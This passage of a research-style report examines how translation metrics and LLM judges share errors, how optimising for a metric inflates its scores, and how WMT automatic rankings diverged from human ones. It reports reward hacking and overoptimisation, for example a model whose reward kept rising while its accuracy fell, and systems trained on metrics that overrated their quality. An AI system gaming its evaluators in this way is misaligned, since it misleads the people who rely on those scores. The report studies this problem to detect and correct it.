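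Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, found that metrics from different families make the same error of scoring longer passages lower. They took professional translations into ten languages, which they assumed had no errors, and joined up to five consecutive segments into passages. All six source-based metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments in every language. On a 100-point scale, where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24, 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi and 1.7 to 13.5 for four metrics based on large language models. Adding a reference weakened the effect but did not remove it. A developer who filters training data with any of these metrics, or with their average, would therefore tend to keep short texts.

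For MetricX-24, the team traced the penalty to training data with too few long, error-free examples, and adjusting for length during training largely removed it. That can't be the whole explanation for the other metrics, because three of the six were general language models given only a prompt with a few examples. In a separate comparison of 1,759 pairs of equally good translations, where both translations in a pair had the same source text, the learned metrics mostly preferred the shorter version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer one in about 59% of cases. Combining metrics could balance out these opposing preferences, but not the penalty, which the metrics share.

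Choosing models from unrelated developers is no guarantee either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, that both got about 22% of a benchmark's questions wrong. On those questions they gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models classified about 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent judges with the same statistical value is

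$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

### Agreement between metrics

Pombal and colleagues measured how closely translation metrics agree when they rank different Chinese translations of the same English source. Four of their results separate the effect of a metric's family from that of its input. MetricX refers to the 2023 version.

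| | MetricX with a reference | MetricX with the source |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (source and reference) | 0.692 | 0.470 |
| CometKiwi (source) | 0.520 | 0.616 |

Metrics from different families agreed more when both had a reference, or both had only the source, than when one had a reference and the other did not. Within a family, the versions of MetricX with and without a reference correlated at 0.548, and COMET and CometKiwi at 0.560. For these metrics, changing the input reduced agreement more than changing the family did, which supports combining source-based and reference-based metrics. XCOMET fits this pattern less well, because its versions with and without a reference correlated at 0.651, more than either did with any metric from the other families.

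As with LaBSE and CometKiwi, however, some of this agreement reflects true quality instead of shared errors. Suppose true quality has variance 1, each metric adds an error of variance $s^2$, and the two errors have correlation $r$. The scores then correlate at

$$c = \frac{1 + r s^2}{1 + s^2}$$

CometKiwi and the source-based MetricX have a correlation of 0.616. Their errors are roughly independent if the error variance $s^2$ is 0.6, but have a correlation of about 0.42 if $s^2$ is 2. A developer who doesn't know how large the errors are cannot tell which value of $s^2$ is closer to the truth.

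Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that more scores of the same kind would not help. Any metric's score $m_j$ can be split in more than one way:

$$m_j = q + e_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

Here $h$ is any quantity that varies between candidates and averages zero. On the right, true quality is higher by $h$ and every metric underrates it by $h$ more, so the scores are the same. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

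A single trusted metric is a poor outside check because its own noise looks like an error that all the other metrics share. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks with independent errors solve this problem. Their method estimates the metrics' errors against each check separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of estimates. The checks' own noise cancels in this covariance. Two human raters would work better as checks than two learned metrics, provided the raters do not make the same mistakes.

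### Interference through training data

Metric interference makes these shared errors matter for evaluation. Pombal and colleagues define it by writing the evaluated output as a function of a metric:

$$\hat{q} = M(x, h(x; M'), r)$$

The metric $M'$ helped produce the translation $h$, which $M$ then scores. Interference occurs if $M$ and $M'$ are the same metric, or if their scores agree for reasons other than both matching human judgments. In indirect interference, $M'$ affects the translation through the system's parameters, so the output becomes $h(x; \theta(M'))$.

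To study the indirect kind, the team trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They either drew the examples at random or took those that one of three source-based metrics scored highest. No two of the three filtered sets shared more than about 3% of their combined examples. The table gives the results for English to Chinese, with XCOMET and MetricX used without a reference.

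| Training data chosen by | BLEU | COMET | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.7 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.2 | 79.3 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| XCOMET | 24.2 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.1 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

Each metric gave its best score to the model trained on the data that metric had selected. The reference-based versions of XCOMET and MetricX showed the same bias, so adding a reference did not remove it. But every filtered model beat the one trained on randomly selected data on all the metrics in the table, including BLEU, so filtering probably did improve translation. The bias only makes it hard to tell which filter was best.

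The self-preference was weaker elsewhere. For both directions into English, the data chosen by CometKiwi gave the best score on every metric, including XCOMET and MetricX. For English to German, filtering with XCOMET raised the XCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0, while BLEU fell from 21.0 to 16.2, COMET from 69.3 to 65.5 and CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2. Here the drop in CometKiwi revealed the problem, even though the two metrics share some developers.

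### Choosing translations with COMET

Direct interference had stronger effects. Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and chose among them by MBR decoding with COMET, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU. The results are again for English to Chinese, but XCOMET and MetricX now use a reference.

| Chosen by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX |
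|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 86.82 | 1.43 |

Choosing translations with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points. A gain of that size would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time, according to a published conversion between score differences and human preferences. Pombal and colleagues think this figure is probably an overestimate, because the conversion assumes that no metric chose the translations.

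CometKiwi also rose, although it uses neither the reference nor the pseudo-references that COMET used. The source-based MetricX improved from 1.34 to 1.17. A developer who chose translations with COMET and checked them with a source-based metric would therefore have seen the choice confirmed, even by a metric from a different family. BLEURT was the only learned metric that got worse, and in the other three language directions every learned metric improved when translations were chosen with COMET.

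Language-model judges showed the same pattern on Chinese-to-English translation. Choosing translations with Prometheus 2 raised their average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, and their scores from a second judge, InstructScore, also improved slightly. But COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

The disagreement comes from a minority of sentences, which the averages don't show. As a baseline in which no metric chose the translations, the team compared greedy translations from Tower-v2-7B and the larger Tower-v2-70B. COMET and chrF agreed on which was better for more than 70% of the sentences. When the team compared greedy translations with ones chosen by COMET, the two metrics still agreed on about 63% of the sentences, but on roughly a third, COMET rose and chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Choosing translations with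 BLEURT distorted COMET's scores similarly but less, even though COMET played no part in the choice.

### What a fall in BLEU means

The loss of more than four BLEU points does not prove that the translations got worse, because BLEU also penalises good paraphrases. Learned metrics give credit for such paraphrases, so using one to choose translations can move the output away from the reference's wording. Yan and colleagues offer this explanation for the BLEU losses they saw when training on COMET and UniTE. Pombal and colleagues note that lexical metrics may be biased against translations chosen by a neural metric, and leave open how much of the gap is real.

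Human scores are therefore better evidence. The team compared COMET with human ratings on English-to-Chinese translations from WMT 2024, where one entry, Tower-v2, had used COMET for MBR decoding. As a comparison without interference, they used GPT-4, which humans rated best for this language pair. For Tower-v2, the relationship between COMET differences and human differences was distorted in the same way as the relationship between COMET and chrF. This shows that COMET overstated the quality of the translations selected with it, but not that they were worse than the greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues tested that more directly with human raters and found that no single metric gave a significant gain over greedy decoding.

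### Correcting the affected score

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It estimates what the affected metric would have scored if it had not influenced the translations:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use the affected metric, and score each one with that metric and several others.
2. Train a regression model to predict the affected metric's score from the other scores.
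3. Score the translations under evaluation with the other metrics only.
4. Feed those scores to the regression model and use its prediction in place of the affected metric's score.

The adjusted score is $\hat{q}_{\text{adj}} = g(m_1, \dots, m_k)$, where $g$ is the learned regression model and the $m_j$ are the other metrics' scores. If a translation has a COMET score of 89, but translations with similar scores on the other metrics normally have a COMET score of 86, the method, which uses no human ratings, replaces 89 with 86.

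The main experiment used COMET as the affected metric and chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX as the predictors. The regression model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The team trained it on Tower-v2's greedy translations and tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT 2024, looking only at comparisons between Tower-v2 and another system.

They measured the result with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives one p-value for the human preference, $p^h$, and one for the metric's preference, $p^m$. The pair scores $1 - |p^h - p^m|$, and soft pairwise accuracy is the average score over pairs. If the p-values are 0.02 and 0.30, the pair scores 0.72. A metric is therefore rewarded for matching the statistical confidence of the human preference, as well as for favoring the same system. The last column covers only comparisons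 with three strong language models.

| Method | All comparisons | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The WMT organisers used an ensemble called AutoRank for their preliminary ranking. They combined two metrics, but Pombal and colleagues rebuilt AutoRank from the four metrics that MintAdjust used, so this is not a test of the official ranking. MintAdjust beat the rebuilt version by 0.008 overall and by 0.037 on strong systems.

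MintAdjust's advantage over uncorrected COMET is much smaller, at only 0.0001 across all comparisons. It did better in seven language pairs, including English to Japanese (0.602 against 0.548), but much worse in English to Ukrainian (0.715 against 0.814). Its gain of 0.007 on strong systems is more useful, since these are the hardest to rank, but still modest. Uncorrected COMET also did better than each of the four metrics that had not been used to choose the translations, so switching to one of these held-out metrics would have made the ranking slightly worse.

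The choice of predictors mattered more than the choice between MintAdjust and a simple average. MintAdjust reached 0.851 with only reference-based metrics as predictors, compared with 0.820 with only source-based metrics and 0.607 with only lexical metrics. "Reference-based" here includes metrics such as XCOMET that also take the source as input. These results come from one affected system and one affected metric, so they may not hold for other combinations.

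MintAdjust also requires information that an outside evaluator may not have. The evaluator has to know which metric influenced the translations and needs some systems that the metric did not influence. These can be different models, since training on all the other systems available to the organisers worked slightly better than training on Tower-v2's greedy output (0.835 against 0.828). But if developers train on filtered data without saying so, an evaluator may mistake an affected system for an unaffected one.

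Regression cannot remove an error that all its inputs share. For the sentence about the unshipped order, MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both gave their best score to the mistranslation, so a prediction based on them would probably also have been high. Tan and colleagues had this problem with Icelandic, even though they used CometKiwi-22 only for selection and evaluated the results with five other metrics.

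### Ensembles of reward models

Research on chatbots had already tested how much protection an ensemble gives when its members have a common origin. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models on identical data. All five started from the same pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed, the random number that sets the order of the training data and the final layer's initial values. A much larger reward model stood in for true human preferences, and in some experiments the team deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training data.

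They compared the mean, the minimum and a third rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k) - \lambda\, \text{variance}(R_1, \dots, R_k)$$

When the team picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the disagreement penalty prevented exploitation altogether. The mean prevented it with clean labels but not with the mislabelled data. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced exploitation, but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single reward model needed that second penalty to be 20 times as large, which lowered performance.

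Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion after varying the pretraining as well. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to produce 25 reward models per size. Reward models of the same size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but diverged on answers selected for a high reward. Two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

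Models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate the same answers, so an ensemble of them offered less protection. When the largest of these models selected summaries of Reddit posts, a single model's choices beat the original system's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other rules for combining scores, contrary to Coste and colleagues' results.

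Even pretraining the ensemble members differently did not stop some kinds of exploitation. A chatbot trained on the ensemble's reward gave about half its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. Summaries from a model trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so no merging rule could have prevented them. A penalty for disagreement is especially weak here, because it is zero when all the members overrate an answer by the same amount.

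The two studies differ partly in what they counted as the truth. Coste and colleagues' true preference was itself a neural network, so an answer that both it and the ensemble overrated would have counted as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for training and two different models as evaluators. They measured less exploitation with the evaluator trained on the same preferences as the ensemble than with the one that wasn't, much as CometKiwi tends to give high scores to translations chosen with COMET.

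Later theory explains the result. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider averaging $n$ reward models drawn from one training procedure. As $n$ grows, a system optimised for the ensemble approaches one optimised for the procedure's average reward, with the difference shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Exploitation disappears if that average equals true quality, but if all the models share a bias, the system learns the bias more precisely.

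The same analysis shows why harder optimisation makes a shared error worse. The ideal optimised system multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If an ensemble scores one of two equally good outputs 2 points too high, the probability of that output relative to the other is multiplied by 7.4 when $\lambda$ is 1 and by about 55 when $\lambda$ is 0.5.

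Recent experiments show that ensembles help but do not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to school mathematics problems with known solutions. Averaging the judges' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using single judges, and it reduced the overstatement of quality. No other rule for combining scores chose significantly better answers than the plain mean, but the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so differences between the rules would have been hard to detect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgment of several evaluators improved at first. With longer training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy on mathematics problems fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

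The members of these ensembles generally judged an answer using the same information, whereas a translation ensemble can add a human reference that its source-based members don't use. The correlations between COMET, CometKiwi and MetricX suggest that adding a reference makes a difference. But a reference can correct a shared error only if the metric using it detects the discrepancy, and on the Icelandic test the learned metrics did not detect that the output was Chinese.

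## Ranking competing systems with several metrics

WMT's annual competition is a practical test of combined metrics. Dozens of teams translate the same texts, and the organisers cannot afford to have people judge every system, so they have used metrics to produce a first ranking. Entrants can guess from earlier years which metrics will be used and are free to optimise for them. Annotators then rate many of the same systems, and their ratings show where the metrics were wrong.

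### Two metrics in 2024

In 2024, the organisers' automatic ranking, AutoRank, averaged each system's scores on one reference-based metric, MetricX-23-XL, and one source-based metric, CometKiwi-DA-XL. According to Slator's *It's LLMs vs. MT Again in WMT24 Preliminary Results* (2024), the organisers chose two distinct metrics to limit bias. Tower, a model from Unbabel, came first in all 11 language pairs. Unbabel also develops the COMET metrics, so the result looked open to bias, but Tom Kocmi, one of the organisers, pointed out that Tower also came first on MetricX.

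Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that in the human ratings, Tower won in 8 of the 11 language pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, won in 9. They think AutoRank rated Tower more favourably than people did probably because Tower chose its translations by MBR decoding with COMET, and AutoRank used the same family of metrics. Tower's MetricX scores were weaker evidence than they seemed, since Pombal and colleagues later found that choosing translations with COMET improves their MetricX scores too. AutoRank overstated Tower's quality, but Tower was still the best system that any team submitted.

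### Five metrics in 2025

The 2025 version of AutoRank used five metrics of three kinds:

- **Language-model judges.** GPT-4.1 and Command A each score a translation from the source alone, using a prompt called GEMBA-ESA.
- **Learned metrics with a reference.** These are MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL, which also read the source.
- **A learned metric without a reference.** This is CometKiwi-XL.

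*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combines source-based and reference-based metrics to balance "their complementary failure modes". Reference-based metrics usually agree better with people when the reference is good, while source-based metrics are less exposed to a bad reference. Because source-based metrics can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language, the organisers named the target language in the judges' prompt.

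The organisers made two exceptions. For language pairs with no human reference, they dropped CometKiwi-XL, because MetricX and XCOMET already score from the source alone in those cases. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody has shown that the learned metrics work, they used only the lexical metric chrF++.

The organisers also used AutoRank to choose which systems people would rate. They took the eight highest-ranked "constrained" systems (open models with at most 20 billion parameters) and filled the remaining places, usually up to 18, with the next best systems of any kind. Systems that people did not rate kept their automatic rank as the official result, so a system that the metrics underrated could miss the human evaluation that might have corrected its rank.

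### One system's score, step by step

The metrics use different scales, so the organisers first convert each system's average score $x$ on a metric. They subtract the median over all systems and divide by the distance between the best score and the lower quartile:

$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{Q_{100} - Q_{25}}$$

This limits how far a single broken system can squeeze the good ones together, the weakness of min-max rescaling. The mean of a system's $z$ values, $\bar{z}$, then becomes a number from 1 (best) to $N$ (worst), where $N$ is the number of systems:

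$$\text{AutoRank} = 1 + (N-1)\,\frac{\bar{z}_{\text{best}} - \bar{z}}{\bar{z}_{\text{best}} - \bar{z}_{\text{worst}}}$$

The table shows this calculation for English to Egyptian Arabic, which had 37 systems. It compares Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with Shy-hunyuan-MT ("Shy" below), an entry built on a 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model. The organisers reverse the sign of MetricX so that higher is better.

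| Metric | Median | Lower quartile | Best | Gemini | $z$, Gemini | $z$, Shy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.552 | 0.526 | 0.658 | 0.552 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Command A judge | 67.7 | 58.7 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 judge | 64.1 | 56.1 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| MetricX-24 | −8.5 | −9.9 | −5.7 | −7.6 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| XCOMET-XL | 0.247 | 0.220 | 0.388 | 0.267 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
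| Mean | | | | | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Shy had the highest mean, so its AutoRank is 1. Mistral-7B had the lowest, −1.68. Gemini's AutoRank is therefore $1 + 36 \times 0.30 / 2.30 \approx 5.7$. The published figure is 5.6, and the difference comes from rounding in the published scores.

Shy ranks above Gemini even though both judges scored Gemini higher, because the three learned metrics scored Shy much higher and carry three fifths of the weight. Shy would also come out ahead if each system were ranked by its lowest $z$ alone, which is 0.38 for Shy and 0.00 for Gemini.

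### What the organisers warned about

The organisers published this ranking with a long list of warnings. Some entrants had optimised their systems for the metrics in AutoRank, either in training or when choosing translations, which can inflate scores. Mixing several kinds of metric should reduce this effect, but the organisers gave two reasons why it might not be enough. First, the learned metrics often correlate strongly with one another. Second, the organisers had included the judges partly to avoid favouring systems that rerank, but the judges were no longer neutral because some entrants had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

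They also warned that for speech, the metrics use an automatic transcript as the source, and it contains recognition errors. A system that correctly translated the speaker's actual words from the recording could lose points for departing from the transcript. Here a source-based metric rewards the mistake, unlike in the earlier example of the reference with the wrong month.

The final report, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), adds a check on copying. CometKiwi-XL gave human references an average score of 0.55 and untranslated copies of the source only 0.23. Replacing the first half of a reference with source text lowered the score to 0.38, slightly below the 0.41 for leaving that half out. So this metric did not reward copying, unlike some of its predecessors.

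The metrics also disagreed a great deal about individual paragraphs. For each paragraph, the organisers sorted the systems into tenths by each metric's score. In 24% of cases, two metrics put the same translation at least six tenths apart. Such disagreements can cancel out over a whole test set, but errors shared by most of the metrics will not.

### The automatic ranking against the human one

The table compares the AutoRank and human rankings in all 16 language pairs that people rated. The correlation is Spearman's, calculated here from the published scores of the machine systems. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. The last two columns give the human score and, in brackets, the official rank, which also counts the human translation as a competitor. A range of ranks means the differences within it were not statistically significant.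 Scores run from 0 to 100, except in the Korean and Japanese-to-Chinese rows, which give MQM penalties as negative numbers.

| Language pair | Correlation | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | −0.27 | 3.2 (11–16) | 60.6 (4) |
| English to Bhojpuri | 0.83 | 1.7 (19) | 94.9 (1) |
| English to Chinese | 0.68 | 88.2 (2–4) | 83.8 (6–11) |
| English to Czech | 0.80 | 87.1 (2) | 88.7 (1) |
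| English to Estonian | 0.77 | 70.3 (5–6) | 78.8 (2) |
| English to Icelandic | 0.95 | 63.2 (5) | 77.6 (2) |
| English to Italian | 0.83 | 78.7 (1–4) | 79.4 (1–4) |
| English to Japanese | 0.63 | 79.9 (8–12) | 85.8 (2–4) |
| English to Korean | 0.87 | −2.5 (1–3) | −2.7 (1–3) |
| English to Maasai | 0.27 | 4.8 (6) | 9.8 (1) |
| English to Russian | 0.69 | 80.2 (2) | 83.4 (1) |
| English to Serbian | 0.88 | 92.2 (2–4) | 94.2 (1) |
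| English to Ukrainian | 0.83 | 88.4 (4–5) | 90.3 (1–3) |
| Czech to German | 0.79 | 87.2 (4–7) | 90.7 (1) |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 0.88 | 91.8 (2–3) | 92.9 (1–2) |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.77 | −6.1 (3–7) | −4.4 (2) |

AutoRank put Shy first in every pair except Bhojpuri. The human raters put it level with the best system only in Italian and Korean, and they placed Gemini in the top group of machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs. AutoRank's overall order still mostly matched the human ranking, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.95, excluding Egyptian Arabic and the two languages ranked by chrF++ alone. The correlations would probably be higher if people had also rated the weak systems that AutoRank screened out, since very bad systems are easy to rank.

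English to Czech is typical. Shy's AutoRank was 1.0 and Gemini's 3.4, although both judges scored Gemini higher, Command A by only 0.1 points. The raters preferred Gemini by 1.6 points and placed Shy second, ahead of DeepSeek-V3, a model almost a hundred times its size. Shy was also the best constrained system in 10 pairs. A researcher who re-annotated 40 of the Serbian documents found it comparable to GPT-4.1 and the human translation. The metrics overrated Shy, but it was a good system, and a developer who trusted them for Czech would still have made a reasonable choice.

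The lexical metric chrF++ agreed with human raters about Shy in Bhojpuri but not in Maasai. In Bhojpuri, it ranked Shy in the lower half, and people scored Shy's output at 1.7. In Maasai, it ranked Shy first, while people ranked it sixth. The Maasai ranking matters little, because translations into Maasai were so poor that even the human one scored only 9.6.

### Egyptian Arabic

AutoRank failed worst on the language pair in the worked example. The table shows the five systems AutoRank ranked highest, followed by the five that people scored highest. The AutoRank values come from the final report and differ slightly from the preliminary ones.

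| System | AutoRank | GPT-4.1 judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 73.3 | 1.4 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 73.9 | 3.2 |
| GemTrans | 3.5 | 69.6 | 3.7 |
| CommandA-WMT | 4.1 | 75.4 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Command A | 8.6 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 84.5 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.0 | 75.7 | 56.8 |
| Claude 4 | 7.8 | 80.0 | 55.7 |

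The organisers observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the required Egyptian Arabic. This probably explains most of the very low human scores. Even a clear translation in the wrong variety would score poorly, so these scores need not indicate garbled text. The raters were consistent, with a correlation of 0.96 between annotators on the texts they all rated, compared with 0.23 for English to Chinese.

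The average went wrong because three of its five metrics correlated negatively with the human ranking. The correlations were −0.43 for MetricX, −0.56 for XCOMET and −0.83 for CometKiwi, compared with 0.74 for the GPT-4.1 judge and 0.39 for the Command A judge. The GPT-4.1 judge gave its five highest scores to the five systems that people preferred, but averaging it with the other four metrics produced a ranking that was worse than chance (−0.27).

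CometKiwi cannot detect which variety the user wanted. MetricX and XCOMET also use a human reference translation, which should have revealed the variety. Raters scored that translation 78.5, above every machine translation, yet both metrics gave their best scores to Shy. COMET-22 had the same fault on the wrong-language pairs in ACES. The judges' prompt named the target language, but Command A still gave its highest score to Algharb.

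### What the entrants had optimised

None of this proves that entrants exploited the metrics. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding and nine reported using quality estimation, but the system descriptions in the findings mostly omit which metric each team used.

Shy is an exception. According to the organisers, its developers trained it by GRPO with two rewards, XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. XCOMET-XXL is a larger version of a metric in AutoRank, and GEMBA is a judging method that AutoRank also uses, but with a different language model. Kocmi and colleagues say only that this "may" explain the drop between the two rankings, and they see similar drops for other systems that used metrics in training or reranking.

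That caution is right, because a firm conclusion would need human ratings of Shy before and after the training on rewards, and the competition has only the finished system. Shy also led Gemini on MetricX and CometKiwi, which it had not trained on, and trailed it on both judges despite the GEMBA reward. In Egyptian Arabic, the raters also gave scores of 2.0 or less to the commercial service ONLINE-B and the general model AyaExpanse-8B, and the findings do not connect either of them with the ranking metrics. The weakness applied to any system that wrote the wrong variety, whether or not its developers had optimised for a metric.

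Command A allows something closer to a before-and-after comparison. The organisers ran the original model, and its developer, Cohere, entered CommandA-WMT, a version with further preference training that also used MBR decoding. People rated both systems in seven of the language pairs that AutoRank scored with its full set of metrics.

| Language pair | AutoRank, original | AutoRank, WMT version | Human score, original | Human score, WMT version |
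|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |
| English to Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English to Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English to Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English to Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech to German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |

AutoRank improved in all seven language pairs and the human score improved in five, so the extra work usually helped. In Czech to German, the human score fell slightly even though the metrics clearly improved. In Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell by more than half while four of the five metrics rose, including both that used the reference. The fifth metric, the GPT-4.1 judge's score, fell from 80.0 to 75.4.

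We would expect exploitation to produce a large rise in metric scores alongside a collapse in quality. But this pattern could also have another cause, such as synthetic training data written in Modern Standard Arabic, and the organisers' use of their own generic prompt for the original model may have affected the comparison. The comparison still shows that a developer tracking progress with AutoRank would have missed the damage.

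### No automatic ranking in 2026

WMT (2026) announced that for 2026 it would publish no preliminary ranking based on metrics and would have people evaluate every system, except perhaps a few obviously broken ones. To make this affordable, it would show raters the weaker systems less and less often as results came in. The raters used contrastive ESA, which shows several translations side by side. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings as *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, which matches the plan.

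References also became scarcer and less independent. Many language pairs had none, and according to WMT, the existing ones were machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic procedure had selected and reviewed. A combined metric may therefore use a reference that shares errors with the systems it is judging.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the competing systems with its own metric before any human scores were available. Corrected machine translation got the best average rank, while translations people wrote from scratch ranked in the middle. Correcting a draft may give better results, or the metric may favour text that began as machine output. The paper leaves that question to the human evaluation.

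Metrics were still included in 2026, but only to test how well they agreed with human judgments. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reprints some of the official results for eight language directions. The first measure of agreement correlates differences between systems' metric scores on the same text with differences between their human scores. The second, soft pairwise accuracy, compares whole systems.

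| Metric | Uses a reference | Same text | Whole systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | no | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | no | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| bytepop_pro10 (an ensemble) | yes | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.826 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| XCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

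A year earlier, language models were strong at comparing whole systems, but *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reported that reference-based metrics still beat them on single segments. By 2026 the best language-model judges led on both tasks without using a reference. The ensemble was about as good as a single judge, so on this evidence combining metrics did not improve accuracy.

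Surprisingly, chrF ranked systems better than every COMET metric did. Learned metrics may have become less reliable because entrants optimised for them, as happened to COMET in 2024. But the 2026 task also asked systems to follow instructions, such as keeping to a glossary or a formal tone, and raters counted failures to do so as errors. A reference that follows the instructions gives chrF some indirect evidence of them, while CometKiwi, which uses no reference, has none. The published figures do not separate the two explanations.

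Because the judges performed well, developers also have reason to optimize for them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that generates several candidates for each segment, has language models compare them in pairs, and outputs the one that wins the most comparisons. On the 2025 test data, this worked much better than scoring each candidate separately. An automatic ranking by similar judges would now have the same problem that COMET had in 2024.

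Another difficulty, seen in *Hy-MT3*, is that a judge can also be a competitor. The paper's main results use the TransRubric metric, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model as the two judges. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest average over the general translation tests, at 94.1, two points above the next system. A different judging method based on an OpenAI model ranked it fourth, though only 0.6 points behind the leader. Its lead under TransRubric may partly reflect a judge's preference for its own style. This did not happen to the same degree in the 2025 competition, where neither GPT-4.1 nor Command A gave its own translations the top score in Czech or Egyptian Arabic.

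### Using metrics to stretch human ratings

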